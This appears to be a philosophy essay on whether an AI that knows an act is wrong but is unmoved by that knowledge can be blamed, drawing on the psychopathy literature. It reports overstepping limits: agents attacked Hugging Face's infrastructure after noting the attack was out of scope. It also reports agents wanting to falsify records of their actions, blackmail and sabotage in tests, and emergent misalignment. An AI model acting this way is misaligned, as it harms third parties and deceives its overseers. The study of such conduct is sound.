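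At first it was unclear whether the agents knew they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they may not have considered the work cheating, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If they did not know, they would have had an excuse of the kind Strawson described.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests the opposite. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts. These included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. Agents often wrote that what they or other agents were doing was unintended. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user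 "only authorizes target server", and not Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Some agents also wondered whether the attack was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack fell outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. One agent that considered it reasoned that reporting the problem was not its task.

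A few agents did hold back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using access it had no right to. In a third case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that asked seems to have dropped the idea.

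These findings have some weaknesses. METR checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unintended, and relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agents' point of view and may have made them look better than they were.

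A chain of thought might also leave out what led to an action. But the agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions did not seem to want to falsify their reasoning, so they were probably not writing it to impress anyone.

### Why a model might do what it calls wrong

One explanation is that the models have no moral motivation. On this view, training taught them to give moral verdicts and to complete tasks, but did not connect the two. Anthropic says that when it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not carry over to models that act. But it is hard to see why any of the Hugging Face agents would have stayed out of the attack for ethical reasons if they had no moral motivation, unless those were not their real reasons.

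Moral considerations may move the models but be outweighed. "Task impossible, peers doing it" sounds like a person who knows better and gives in. The models in Lynch and colleagues' tests turned to blackmail when they could not otherwise reach their goals, which also seems to fit. But an indifferent agent would behave the same way. The linen salesman, for example, has no reason to lie to a guesthouse owner who is already offering the full price.

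To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the goal fixed and make the harm worse. If the models then held back more often, the harm itself must be affecting what they do. The agent that kept its access to Hugging Face but would not delete anything roughly fits this pattern, but it is only one case.

A model might instead be playing a role. Language models learn partly from fiction, and in stories about a company that plans to shut down its AI, the AI tends to fight back. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as saying that the original cause of the blackmail was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the character it wanted Claude to have, along with stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the material had nothing to do with the blackmail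 scenario. We would expect this if the model had been acting out an idea of what AIs are like. Role-playing explains the Hugging Face attack less easily, because nobody had put those agents in a story about an evil AI, though a hacking test does arguably cast the model as a hacker.

The models may also have suspected a test. A model that thinks the executive and the company are fictional may see no harm in the blackmail, and in Lynch and colleagues' experiments it would be right. The same suspicion could make a model behave better than usual, which is another reason to be careful with the recent good results. The Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test, but the company they attacked was real, and at least one agent wrote of a "massive real HF security breach". The agents could have thought the attack was part of the test, but METR found no agent that decided it was.

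These explanations may each be right about different models, or about the same model on different occasions. Blame depends most on whether moral considerations influence a model at all, and experiments on training offer some evidence about that.

### Whether moral training changes conduct

Anthropic trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and tested how often they blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the model faced similar temptations and resisted them only reduced the average rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also deliberated about its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

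Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model faced no temptation in these examples. If its moral judgments had no effect on its conduct, learning to advise other people should not have made it behave better. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, though, and the model might have learned, without caring about the outcome, to write out ethical deliberation that then influenced its next step. Even so, its moral reasoning would be affecting what it did, which is not true of the indifferent AI.

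In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Since the code was insecure in both cases, the model apparently generalized from something like the ill intent of giving it to an unsuspecting user.

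Emergent misalignment is hard to explain unless the network represents harmful conduct in a fairly general way and that representation affects its output. It is therefore evidence against the idea that the network doesn't use the moral information it contains. But a representation can affect behaviour without motivating the model to be good, just as a con man's knowledge of what hurts people affects what he does to them. So emergent misalignment does not show that a model treats harm to other people as a reason to stop.

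### Network, running copy or character

"The model" could mean at least three things when we ask whether it knew that an act was wrong. It could mean the trained network, a large set of numbers that a developer can copy onto any number of machines. It could mean one running instance, a copy working on a particular task with its own record of what has happened so far. Or it could mean the character the network presents, such as a polite assistant called Claude. Training and instructions can change this character.

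In the linen case, the auditor asks the purchasing agent about lying some time after it lied. In a real company, a fresh instance might well answer him. Its answer would show what the network can say, but the instance that wrote to the mill owner might never have considered the question. Shen and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because they asked about values and tested choices of action independently, so one instance stated the values and another chose the action. METR's transcripts are better evidence, because the same instance that called the attack out of bounds sometimes went on to take part.

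METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that about 95 per cent of them were instances of a single research model. If each instance is an agent, most joined in and at least one refused, so they may deserve different verdicts. If the network is the agent, it refused at least once and took part hundreds of times. It might then be like a person who resists a temptation once and gives in all the other times, except that a person remembers having resisted, whereas one instance has no access to what another decided unless somebody passes it on.

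If Anthropic is right that stories about evil AIs led to the blackmail, the network may have produced a ruthless character's conduct much as a novelist who knows that blackmail is wrong writes a villain who does not care. An indifferent AI has to be a single agent with both the knowledge and the indifference, but here the knowledge might belong to the network and the indifference to the character. The comparison with a novelist is limited, because a network playing a villain can send real emails. Somebody may well be to blame for those emails, but we cannot simply combine the network's knowledge with the character's motives and blame the combination as if it were one agent.

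### How close real systems come

Current models fit the first half of the stipulated case, knowing right from wrong, fairly well, since they usually state human moral norms accurately, even if some of this is imitation. They fit the second half, not caring, less well, because training in moral reasoning changes what they do, and a few of the Hugging Face agents held back for what they described as ethical reasons. The closest match is a run in which an agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds and continued anyway. That agent was misaligned and seems to have known enough to stop, but we cannot tell from one run whether it gave moral considerations no weight or too little. As a group, the models look more like people with weak and unreliable scruples than like the idealised psychopath.

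Good behaviour doesn't rule out indifference either. Despite the perfect scores on the blackmail test, Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

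## Whether knowing the rules amounts to knowing that an act is wrong

The linen salesman and the purchasing agent can both explain why their lies were wrong, which would normally convince us that they know the lies were wrong. In 2007, Levy argued that psychopaths lack this knowledge even when they can recite the rules, and that they are therefore much less to blame for the harm they do.

### Blame for breaking a convention

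Matravers, in *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, quotes the main premises. Together with Levy's own later summary, they give roughly this argument:

1. Psychopaths do not grasp what distinguishes moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They think it is wrong to hurt people only because there is a rule against it.
2. They are not at fault for this, because they are not responsible for having become psychopaths.
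3. Breaking a mere rule is a different kind of wrong from a moral wrong, and it usually deserves much less blame.
4. So psychopaths are much less to blame for harming someone than a normal person would be. At most, they are to blame for breaking a convention.

The argument extends an excuse we already accept in everyday life. Suppose a dinner guest says he would rather not eat nuts, but does not mention that he is allergic to them. His host puts them in the salad anyway, and he ends up in hospital. We can blame her for being inconsiderate, but we should not blame her for endangering his life, because she had no way of knowing she was doing so. Levy's psychopath is in a similar position if he can understand an assault only as breaking a rule.

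He may deserve even less blame than this suggests. Levy explains that many conventions have moral backing because people plan around them. Someone who jumps a queue breaks a rule, but also lets down the people who expected everyone to wait their turn. A psychopath who does not see why other people's distress matters would not see why this matters either. He would then deserve only the blame that goes with breaking a trivial convention, so the salesman's lie to the guesthouse owner would be about as blameworthy as breaking a rule of fashion.

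Matravers objects that Levy reaches his conclusion too quickly. He doubts that the distinction between moral and conventional rules matters much in itself, since moral rules may simply tend to cover more serious wrongs. If seriousness is what counts, a psychopath who knows that stabbing someone is far worse than parking badly could deserve a great deal of blame for a stabbing, even if he thinks both acts are wrong only because a rule forbids them.

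The inference also depends on treating moral ignorance like ignorance of fact. The host did not know about the allergy, whereas the salesman knows about the guesthouse owner's finances and, if Levy is right, the only thing he fails to see is why they matter. Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Levy, think both kinds of ignorance excuse a person unless the ignorance is their own fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the policemen who killed Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. On Rosen's view, if they did not know they were doing wrong, they were blameworthy only if their ignorance was their own fault. Many people would accept this principle for the host but reject it for the policemen.

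Those who do accept it blame a person for his ignorance only if it resulted from something he did while aware that it was wrong, such as refusing to listen to someone who could have corrected him. A psychopath whose condition began in childhood probably made no such choice. The purchasing agent is even less likely to have made one, because its developers decided how to train it.

Levy hoped to settle the matter without first deciding what moral responsibility requires, because philosophers disagree about that even more than they do about psychopaths. According to Matravers, Kantians would look for a defect in the psychopath's practical reasoning and Humeans for a lack of sympathy, while Aristotelians think that grasping morality takes both intellect and emotion. Matravers doubts that Levy can avoid this dispute, and the disagreement about moral ignorance suggests that he is right to doubt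 it.

### Tracking and believing

By 2014, Levy no longer treated the moral/conventional task as a test of morality as such. In his newer argument, he grants that psychopaths can sort wrongs into the usual categories but denies that this amounts to moral knowledge. He argues that knowing that an act is wrong requires believing that it is, and that people can track how others use the word "wrong" without having that belief.

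After a few years in a village, an anthropologist may be able to say which foods are taboo, and even predict what the villagers would say about a dish they have never seen. She knows a lot about their morality, but she does not think eating the taboo foods is wrong, and she stops avoiding them when she goes home.

This is why Levy thinks that the forced-choice study of prisoners tested only their predictions of what most people would say. An anthropologist could have passed it, and telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each category made it even easier. Levy suggests that the prisoners with more of the emotional traits did worse because they had to rely on their own judgment when they could not work out the usual answer.

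This shows that the prisoners could have passed the test without moral beliefs, but not that they did. Most people would give the same answers whether they were stating their own view or predicting other people's, so we would also expect a good score from a prisoner who sincerely believed that the acts were wrong.

Levy also explains why psychopaths might learn the categories but not understand why a teacher's permission fails to make a wrong act right. He thinks moral facts are not the only facts that are independent of authority. A teacher cannot make a full bucket light by saying so, because its weight depends on the water in it. In the same way, she cannot make it all right to hit a child by permitting it, because what is wrong with hitting depends partly on the distress it causes. Someone to whom distress means little will find it hard to see why her permission changes nothing, but he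 can still learn that hitting is one of the things people call wrong.

If psychopaths only track other people's verdicts, their own verdicts should sometimes differ. Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain from making a good impression. He suggests asking about small psychological harms that participants have not seen anyone react to before, such as failing to listen to someone or put them at ease, and hiding these harms in short stories. Normal people should notice the harms easily, while psychopaths should struggle to.

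*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found a link between psychopathic traits and judgments about causing distress. This gives Levy some support, though the finding is only about members of the public. But failing Levy's own test would not prove a lack of moral belief, because an absent-minded person might miss the same slights and still sincerely believe that it is wrong to hurt people.

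The online survey in *Beyond Trolleyology* counts slightly against Levy's view. It suggests that people with more psychopathic traits also differ from others in what they think society accepts. If they were merely tracking other people's verdicts, we would expect them to judge this accurately.

### No motivation, no moral judgment

The traditional argument that psychopaths lack moral knowledge relies on motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Other motives can outweigh this one, so a salesman who felt slightly reluctant to lie, and lied anyway, could still have judged that it was wrong. The psychopath has no such motivation, so on this view he does not sincerely judge the act wrong, even if he says it is.

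Externalists think that moral judgment and motivation are separate. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, explains that they usually follow David Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone to act. Most people who believe that lying is wrong also want to do the right thing, or to be kind to the person they are dealing with. On the externalist view, this desire keeps them from lying, and someone without it could still believe that lying is wrong.

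The standard example is the amoralist, who knows that an act is wrong and does not care at all. If such a person is possible, internalism is false. Internalists reply that he uses the word "wrong" in inverted commas, meaning only that other people call the act wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks real psychopaths do this, using moral talk to manipulate people or to seem to conform. He bases this view on their weak automatic reactions to words such as "murder", not on internalism.

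Levy's argument does not depend on internalism either. He argues that psychopaths do not believe the moral judgments they voice, in the most ordinary sense of "believe", and that they would deny some of these judgments if they answered candidly. An externalist could accept both claims. But a candid denial might be hard to interpret, because an amoralist could also say that the rules "don't apply to me" and mean only that he does not intend to follow them.

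Studying psychopaths is a difficult way to settle the dispute about internalism, because externalists will say that psychopaths make moral judgments without caring, while internalists will say that these are not really moral judgments. *Psychopathy and internalism* (Kumar, 2016) tries to get around this by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category that science can investigate as chemists investigated water. We could then find out which mental states are moral judgments without first assuming anything about motivation. Kumar argues that, by a leading criterion of this sort, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. They are therefore not clear cases of people who make moral judgments, so they are not counterexamples to internalism. Kumar still thinks that internalism has an empirical problem, because it cannot explain psychopaths' moral deficits.

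Denham is more favourable to internalism. The philosopher Iris Murdoch held that we discover what morality requires by paying compassionate attention to particular people, and that seeing it accurately motivates us. Denham argues that psychopaths have deficits in both moral thinking and moral motivation, as we should expect if the two depend on each other. But two abilities can fail together without either depending on the other, as when a stroke affects both speech and the right hand.

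### Other ways to know, and whether less is enough

Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols reply to Levy that psychopaths may be able to learn moral norms without seeing suffering as a reason against an act. Acts can be wrong for other reasons. A psychopath might sincerely believe that lying is dishonourable, or that God forbids it, even if the victim's feelings mean nothing to him. Levy allows for this, but thinks the victim's distress is the central reason for condemning serious harm to other people, so someone who doesn't grasp that reason still deserves much less blame.

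That answer works better for assault than for the lies in the linen case. If the mill owner never finds out that the competitor's offer was false, the lie may cause her no distress. The purchasing agent told the auditor that the lie was wrong for a different reason, because it stopped the owner from deciding for herself what she could afford. A salesman who is blind to distress could still understand this.

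Psychopaths may also have more empathy than Levy assumes. *What can philosophers learn from psychopathy?* cites at least four studies in which they scored normally on a questionnaire about concern for others. Only one study found low scores, and only in one subtype. Researchers tend to dismiss the normal scores because psychopaths lie. According to the paper, we should be cautious, since what psychopaths say often does not match what they do or how their bodies react, but lying is not the only possible explanation.

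Others question whether blame requires moral understanding. Levy notes that Vargas and Nichols, and also Blair, have suggested that a psychopath could be at least partly responsible if he understands only that an act is against the rules or the law.

Knowing that an act is forbidden cannot by itself make someone blameworthy for doing it. A man who hides refugees from a murderous government knows that he is breaking the law, but he deserves no blame. The act also has to be wrong, as the salesman's lie was. But if the salesman can see the lie only as disobedience, it is not obvious why we should blame him for anything worse.

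It seems more promising to require only that the salesman knows about the harm. He knows that his lie will cost the guesthouse owner money she can hardly spare, which is a large part of what makes it wrong. Knowing this is not the same as believing that the lie is wrong, since dentists also know that they cause pain. But dentists have a justification and the salesman knows that he has none, so it is hard to name any further fact he would need to learn. Levy would say that the salesman does not understand why her loss matters, and Levy's critics would say that this is what we blame the salesman for.

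### Five standards for the purchasing agent

These arguments suggest at least five things an agent might have to know or believe about an act to be blameworthy for it. An indifferent AI meets some of these standards by definition.

| Standard | Does an indifferent AI meet it by definition? | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can predict that people would call the act wrong | Yes | How well it does in unusual cases |
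| It believes that the act is forbidden | Mostly | Whether it recognises the act as one that the norm covers |
| It believes that the act harms someone | No | Whether it believes that the victim is real and will lose something |
| It believes that the act is wrong | No | Whether it shares the norm or only knows that people have it |
| It appreciates why the act is wrong | No | Whether being able to explain the reason is enough |

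If an indifferent AI has beliefs at all, it believes that human morality forbids lying. The hotel chain had also told the purchasing agent not to deceive anyone. But to believe that its message was forbidden, the agent had to realise that the message was a lie. In the linen case, we assume that it did, but we would have to check this in a real system. Buyers' emails often mention a competitor's lower offer, so a model might write that a competitor has offered 8 per cent less without registering that it had made this up.

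The definition does not mention harm, and an AI could know every moral rule and still be mistaken about who would suffer. The mill owner had told the purchasing agent that she barely breaks even, so it had the relevant information. But it might have taken her for a character in a test, as some models may have done with the executive in the blackmail experiments.

It is harder to say whether the agent believes that the lie is wrong, because the anthropologist may represent the villagers' norms as accurately as the villagers do without accepting them. The agent might represent the norm against lying as true, or merely as something that humans accept. An externalist can allow either possibility, but an internalist has to say that the agent does not sincerely judge the lie to be wrong, because the norm does not motivate it. Kumar's approach would require us to examine the system itself, and a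 criterion that scientists developed for human minds might not suit such a system.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief has to be in the agent's mind when it acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Haji's example of Tara, who can be blameworthy for her third gin and tonic even if she is not thinking, as she drinks it, that it is wrong to get drunk. Levy disagrees, arguing that we can reasonably expect people to avoid a wrong only if they can reason explicitly about it, which they cannot do with a consideration they are unaware of. The purchasing agent had the rule against lying available when it wrote to the mill owner, but it may not have considered the rule. If the agent wrote out a chain of thought, the auditor could look for the rule there.

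Even a clear statement in the chain of thought might not be conclusive. Rosen points out that it is hard to distinguish a person who acts against a judgment he still holds from one who loses confidence in the judgment and persuades himself otherwise. The agent that noted that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope, and then carried on because its peers were doing it, could have been acting against its own judgment or could have talked itself out of it.

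The strictest of the five standards, appreciating why the lie was wrong, has a modest reading and a demanding one. On the modest reading, the agent must be able to explain what is wrong with the lie and apply the explanation to new cases. Researchers can test for both abilities. Denham's discussion of pictures suggests the demanding reading. Some people with brain damage cannot see a painting as a picture of anything. Given an enormous rule book for translating lines and colours into objects, such a person could still work out that a painting shows a bowl of fruit, but he would not see the fruit in it.

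Denham argues that moral judgment is normally more like seeing the fruit. A language model's moral answers may be more like those of the person with the rule book, although the model learned from examples rather than from a list of rules. If appreciation includes being moved by what one sees, as Murdoch thought, an indifferent AI lacks it by definition.

### Evidence that could separate prediction from belief

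An indifferent AI's conduct would be limited evidence of what it believes. If the purchasing agent hid its lie from the hotel chain, this would show only that it expected people to object. It could not show that it believes lying is wrong by refusing to lie, because the norm against lying does not motivate it. Evidence of that belief would have to come from its other judgments or from the network's internal workings.

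Researchers could start by separating what people think is right from what is right. The survey in *Beyond Trolleyology* similarly separated people's own standards from society's. With an AI model, researchers could also change the facts about public opinion, for example by telling it that nearly everyone in a town approves of inventing rival offers when the supplier is a foreigner, and then asking whether doing so is wrong there. A model that merely reports local opinion would answer no, while one that believes such lies are wrong should answer that the town is mistaken and give reasons consistent with its answers about other cases.

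Passing this test would not be conclusive. Models are trained on many arguments that a whole society was wrong about something, so a model might just be predicting what a thoughtful person would say about the town.

Researchers could therefore look for the belief where nobody has asked for a moral verdict. If the purchasing agent believes that it wronged the mill owner, this should affect its other conclusions, such as whether the chain owes her a refund, or whether a clerk who told her the truth was being disloyal. Researchers could also alter the network's internal estimate of public opinion, if they could find it. If the model's own verdicts always changed to match, it would probably only be predicting public opinion. Belief would be more plausible if the verdicts stayed the same but changed when researchers altered the model's information about the harm.

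Levy's proposed test for psychopaths would be harder to use on a language model. It depends on harms that the participant has never seen anyone react to, and a model has probably read about almost every way one person can slight another. The pressure to give acceptable answers is also harder to remove. Dolan and Fullam could keep the boys' answers from the custodial staff, but a model's developers have usually rewarded it for good moral answers before anyone tests it.

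An internalist would not accept any of these results as proof of moral belief, because an indifferent AI that passed every test would still be unmoved. But such an AI would know that it had lied, that the lie had cost the mill owner money she needed, and that it had no justification. It would use this information consistently in its reasoning. An internalist who wanted to excuse the AI on the grounds that it didn't know the lie was wrong would have to explain why knowing all this was not enough for blame.

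## Whether an agent that cannot be moved by moral reasons can be blamed

Even if the purchasing agent knew that its lie to the mill owner was wrong, it could still have an excuse if neither her finances nor the value of honesty could have moved it not to lie. Many philosophers accept this kind of excuse, and the linen salesman could claim it too if he really is the idealised psychopath.

### Why blame might require moral competence

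The usual argument against blaming an agent that cannot be moved by moral reasons is that it would be unfair. When we blame someone, we hold her to a demand to have acted otherwise, and it seems unfair to demand what a person cannot do. A teacher who punishes a deaf pupil for not following a shouted instruction treats him unfairly, even if the instruction was sensible.

R. Jay Wallace built a theory of responsibility on this idea in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He holds that it is fair to hold people to moral obligations only if they can grasp the reasons behind those obligations and control their behaviour accordingly. Susan Wolf's *Freedom within Reason* (1990) similarly requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) report in their review that Wolf works from cases such as hypnosis, kleptomania and duress, where we doubt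 that people are responsible for what they do. Her requirement treats praise and blame differently. We can praise a buyer who is too kind to be capable of cheating the mill owner, because he has the ability Wolf requires, but we cannot blame a buyer who cannot help cheating her, because he lacks it.

Wallace counts psychopaths among the accepted exemptions from responsibility and tries to explain why they are exempt. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, doubts that people agree on this exemption, and argues for it instead of assuming it. Baxter argues that nobody is responsible for failing to act on reasons they cannot recognise as reasons. Psychopaths cannot recognise reasons that come from other people's needs and interests, so they are not responsible for failing to act on them. Baxter compares the psychopath to a man with a paranoid delusion who attacks a stranger because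 he thinks the stranger is a hostile alien. The psychopath has no such false belief, but he too is unable to respond to a reason he has, because he cannot see other people as valuable.

Baxter does not think a lack of concern is an excuse by itself, since it would then excuse every callous person. The excuse depends on being unable to recognise moral reasons, and the tests of real psychopaths leave it doubtful how many of them have this inability. It is also doubtful whether Baxter's argument covers the purchasing agent, which could say exactly why the mill owner's situation counted against the lie. If being able to say this is enough for recognising a reason, the agent would need a different excuse, namely that it could not act on the reason it recognised.

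### A fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, allow for both excuses. On their view, an agent is accountable for a wrong only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. She may lack that opportunity because of her circumstances, such as a threat, or because she lacks normative competence, which has the cognitive and volitional parts described earlier. If a man acts with malice because of a serious mental illness, his victims may still have hard feelings towards him, but their resentment tends to fade when they learn that he had no real chance to do otherwise.

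A competent agent, in this sense, can step back from what she wants and ask whether it is worth pursuing. Brink and Nelkin point out that animals and small children act intentionally too. Some even deliberate and control their impulses, but mainly to get things they already want. The purchasing agent found an effective way to lower the price, which shows that it could reason about means, but not that it could have decided a lower price wasn't worth a lie.

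The volitional part matters because people sometimes know what they ought to do but cannot do it. Brink mentions addiction, paralysing fear and severe depression, as well as Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker. An explosion drove an iron bar through Gage's skull, and afterwards he had great difficulty doing what he judged he should. Brink adds that someone who cannot resist a desire may still be able to get round it, as an alcoholic does by throwing out his drink.

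Brink doubts that either kind of incompetence excuses psychopaths. On the cognitive side, he compares them to colour-blind drivers, who cannot tell red from green but can tell which light is on by its position. A person who feels nothing for others can likewise learn that assault harms people and that it is wrong. This may take him more effort, but many people find it harder than others to avoid doing wrong, and we do not usually excuse them for that.

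Brink takes a volitional excuse more seriously, because psychopaths often run large risks for trivial ends. But they also tend to behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is assessing them, which suggests that they can control themselves. To show that they cannot, we would need histories of their decisions in which they rarely acted rightly. Brink found no strong case for a volitional excuse in the evidence available in 2013.

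A psychopath who behaves well in front of an assessor shows that he can do what morality requires, but not that a moral reason could get him to do it. The salesman may be honest with a new customer only because he wants her to come back. Under Brink's standard, an agent must regularly conform to sufficient reasons, but someone might "conform" to a moral reason by doing what it favours for a different reason.

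Blame may also depend on more than competence. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink cannot explain why it matters morally that an agent did not know its act was wrong. For Brink, ignorance does not excuse an agent that could have known better, so that agent may be as culpable as one that knew.

### Responding to one reason and responding to all of them

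John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the most detailed theory of how responsive to reasons an agent has to be. They call the kind of process that produces an act, such as ordinary deliberation, its mechanism. On their theory, the agent is morally responsible only if the mechanism is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out what this involves in *A Problem for Guidance Control*.

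The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, meaning that there is a range of possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Some of these reasons must be moral, and the situations must form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini imagine somebody who buys a concert ticket for $50, and who would have recognised that $5 million was too much to pay but not that $6 million was. We should doubt that he is responsible for buying the ticket.

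The mechanism must also be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation where the same mechanism operates, the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be moral.

Requiring only one situation seems very weak. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets a similarly weak standard, but intuitively that is not enough to make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require more receptivity. They do not require more reactivity because they believe it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all such reasons. On this view, if the salesman would tell the truth to avoid getting caught, he can act on a reason he recognises, and he could use that same ability to tell the truth for the guesthouse owner's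 sake.

Alfred Mele objected with a case much like Brink's agoraphobe. Fred is too afraid to leave his house for his daughter's wedding, but he would go out if it were on fire, so he is weakly reactive. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home, because his urge to stay was strong but not irresistible. But they would not be inclined to blame him. They use "responsible" to mean that someone is a candidate for praise or blame, and suggest that whether to blame him may depend partly on how drastic an incentive he needed. So an AI could be morally responsible under their theory without being culpable.

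Fred's fear holds him back whatever his reason for going out, but a psychopath may react readily to penalties and never to moral reasons as such. Fear of prison and concern for a victim might influence conduct by separate routes, and a person might have only one of them. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy points to at least two sub-systems for receptivity and at least two for reactivity. If so, an agent who can react to one kind of reason may be unable to react to another. Glenn, Focquaert and Raine (2015) reviewed the research on psychopathy in light of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They suggest that views of this type, if understood to require responsiveness to both prudential and moral reasons, imply that psychopaths have diminished responsibility or none.

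Todd and Tognazzini find a similar gap in receptivity. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but for some reason he cannot see yours that way. The theory seems to make him responsible for slapping you, which seems unfair to them. They then suppose that Tony cannot see anyone's pain as a reason, which brings him close to the idealised psychopath, and the problem remains. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the particular reason against the act. For the purchasing agent, we could add that it must have been able to react to that reason. Fischer has since argued that the theory can do without the claim that an agent who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, so the theory might survive this addition.

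### An AI that avoids fines but not injuries

A hypothetical experiment shows where these theories differ. Researchers give a purchasing agent 100 scenarios, each with two ways to fill an order, one 2 per cent cheaper than the other. They then add one sentence to each scenario, stating that the cheaper way will injure a worker at the supplier. In another version, the added sentence states that the hotel chain will be fined more than it saves. They also rerun the original scenarios unchanged, because language models do not always make the same choice twice.

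When the researchers ask the AI at the end of each run what counted against the cheaper option, it names the injury in 98 of 100 scenarios. But adding the injury changes its choice in only 4 of 100 pairs, about as often as repeating the scenario unchanged (3 of 100). Adding the fine changes its choice in 90 of 100.

The injury therefore seems to make a difference of 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −4 to 6. The AI may ignore injuries completely, or it may avoid them about one time in twenty. The researchers would need more than 5,000 pairs of each kind to reliably distinguish a true rate of 4 per cent from one of 3 per cent. The effect of the fine is far too large to be due to chance.

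| View | Verdict on these figures | A fact that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rational self-governance is enough | Responsible, because it adjusts its choices to costs | It cannot pursue a goal consistently in other tasks |
| Wallace and Wolf | Excused, because it shows no ability to act on the moral reason | It avoids the cheaper option when the injury is grave |
| Brink and Nelkin | Excused, if competence includes acting on moral reasons | It regularly holds back when there is no fine |
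| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible, if the mechanism is its own, though blame is a further question | Separate mechanisms handle fines and injuries |
| The same theory, if reactivity is not all of a piece | Probably not responsible | Some moral reason reliably changes its choice |

Brink and Nelkin's row contains an "if" because "conform" is ambiguous. Brink treats the good behaviour of psychopaths in front of assessors as a sign of competence, and the AI's 90 changes show that it too can turn down a cheaper option when it has an incentive to. But in a scenario without a fine, nothing the AI responds to favours protecting the worker, so it is hard to see what opportunity it had to avoid the injury. In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, Morse (2023) questions whether fair opportunity adds anything to the specific requirements of competence and situational control. Here it seems to add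 something, because it gives us a reason to prefer the stricter reading of "conform".

Fischer and Ravizza's verdict depends on how the AI is built. If a separate filter blocks any order that would incur a fine, the 90 changes are evidence about the filter, not about the process that chose to injure the worker. Brink and Nelkin prefer to ask about the capacities of the whole agent, so they would have to decide whether the filter was part of it. The 98 correct answers may not meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the AI recognise the injury as a sufficient reason to do otherwise, because the AI might only be predicting what people would call a reason.

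Some philosophers, such as Talbert, could blame the AI without settling any of this, because they do not think blame requires moral competence.

### Whether a different prompt or more training counts

Saying that the purchasing agent "could have" told the mill owner the truth can mean that the same network might have done so with a different prompt, after more training, or exactly as it was when it wrote to her.

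Training can give a network almost any disposition, so a developer could make the purchasing agent scrupulously honest. If that possibility counted as an ability to be honest, hardly any AI would have an incapacity excuse. By the same standard, we could blame a Danish tourist for ignoring a cry for help in Portuguese, on the grounds that she could have taken lessons. She was able to learn Portuguese, but she was not able to understand it when she heard the cry. She could at least have booked the lessons herself, whereas the purchasing agent cannot arrange its own training.

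Fischer and Ravizza's method also counts against including further training, because it varies the situation while keeping the kind of mechanism fixed, and enough retraining would produce a different mechanism. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, argues more generally that responsibility depends only on the capacities an agent has when it acts. An agent's past may explain those capacities or be evidence of them, but it does not otherwise matter. On this view, we could neither excuse the purchasing agent merely because its developers made it indifferent nor blame it merely because they might later have made it better.

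Unlike Agule, Fischer and Ravizza hold that a morally responsible agent must have gone through a process of taking responsibility, which includes coming to see itself as a fair target of attitudes such as resentment. An AI that had never done so would not be morally responsible on their theory, however well it responded to reasons.

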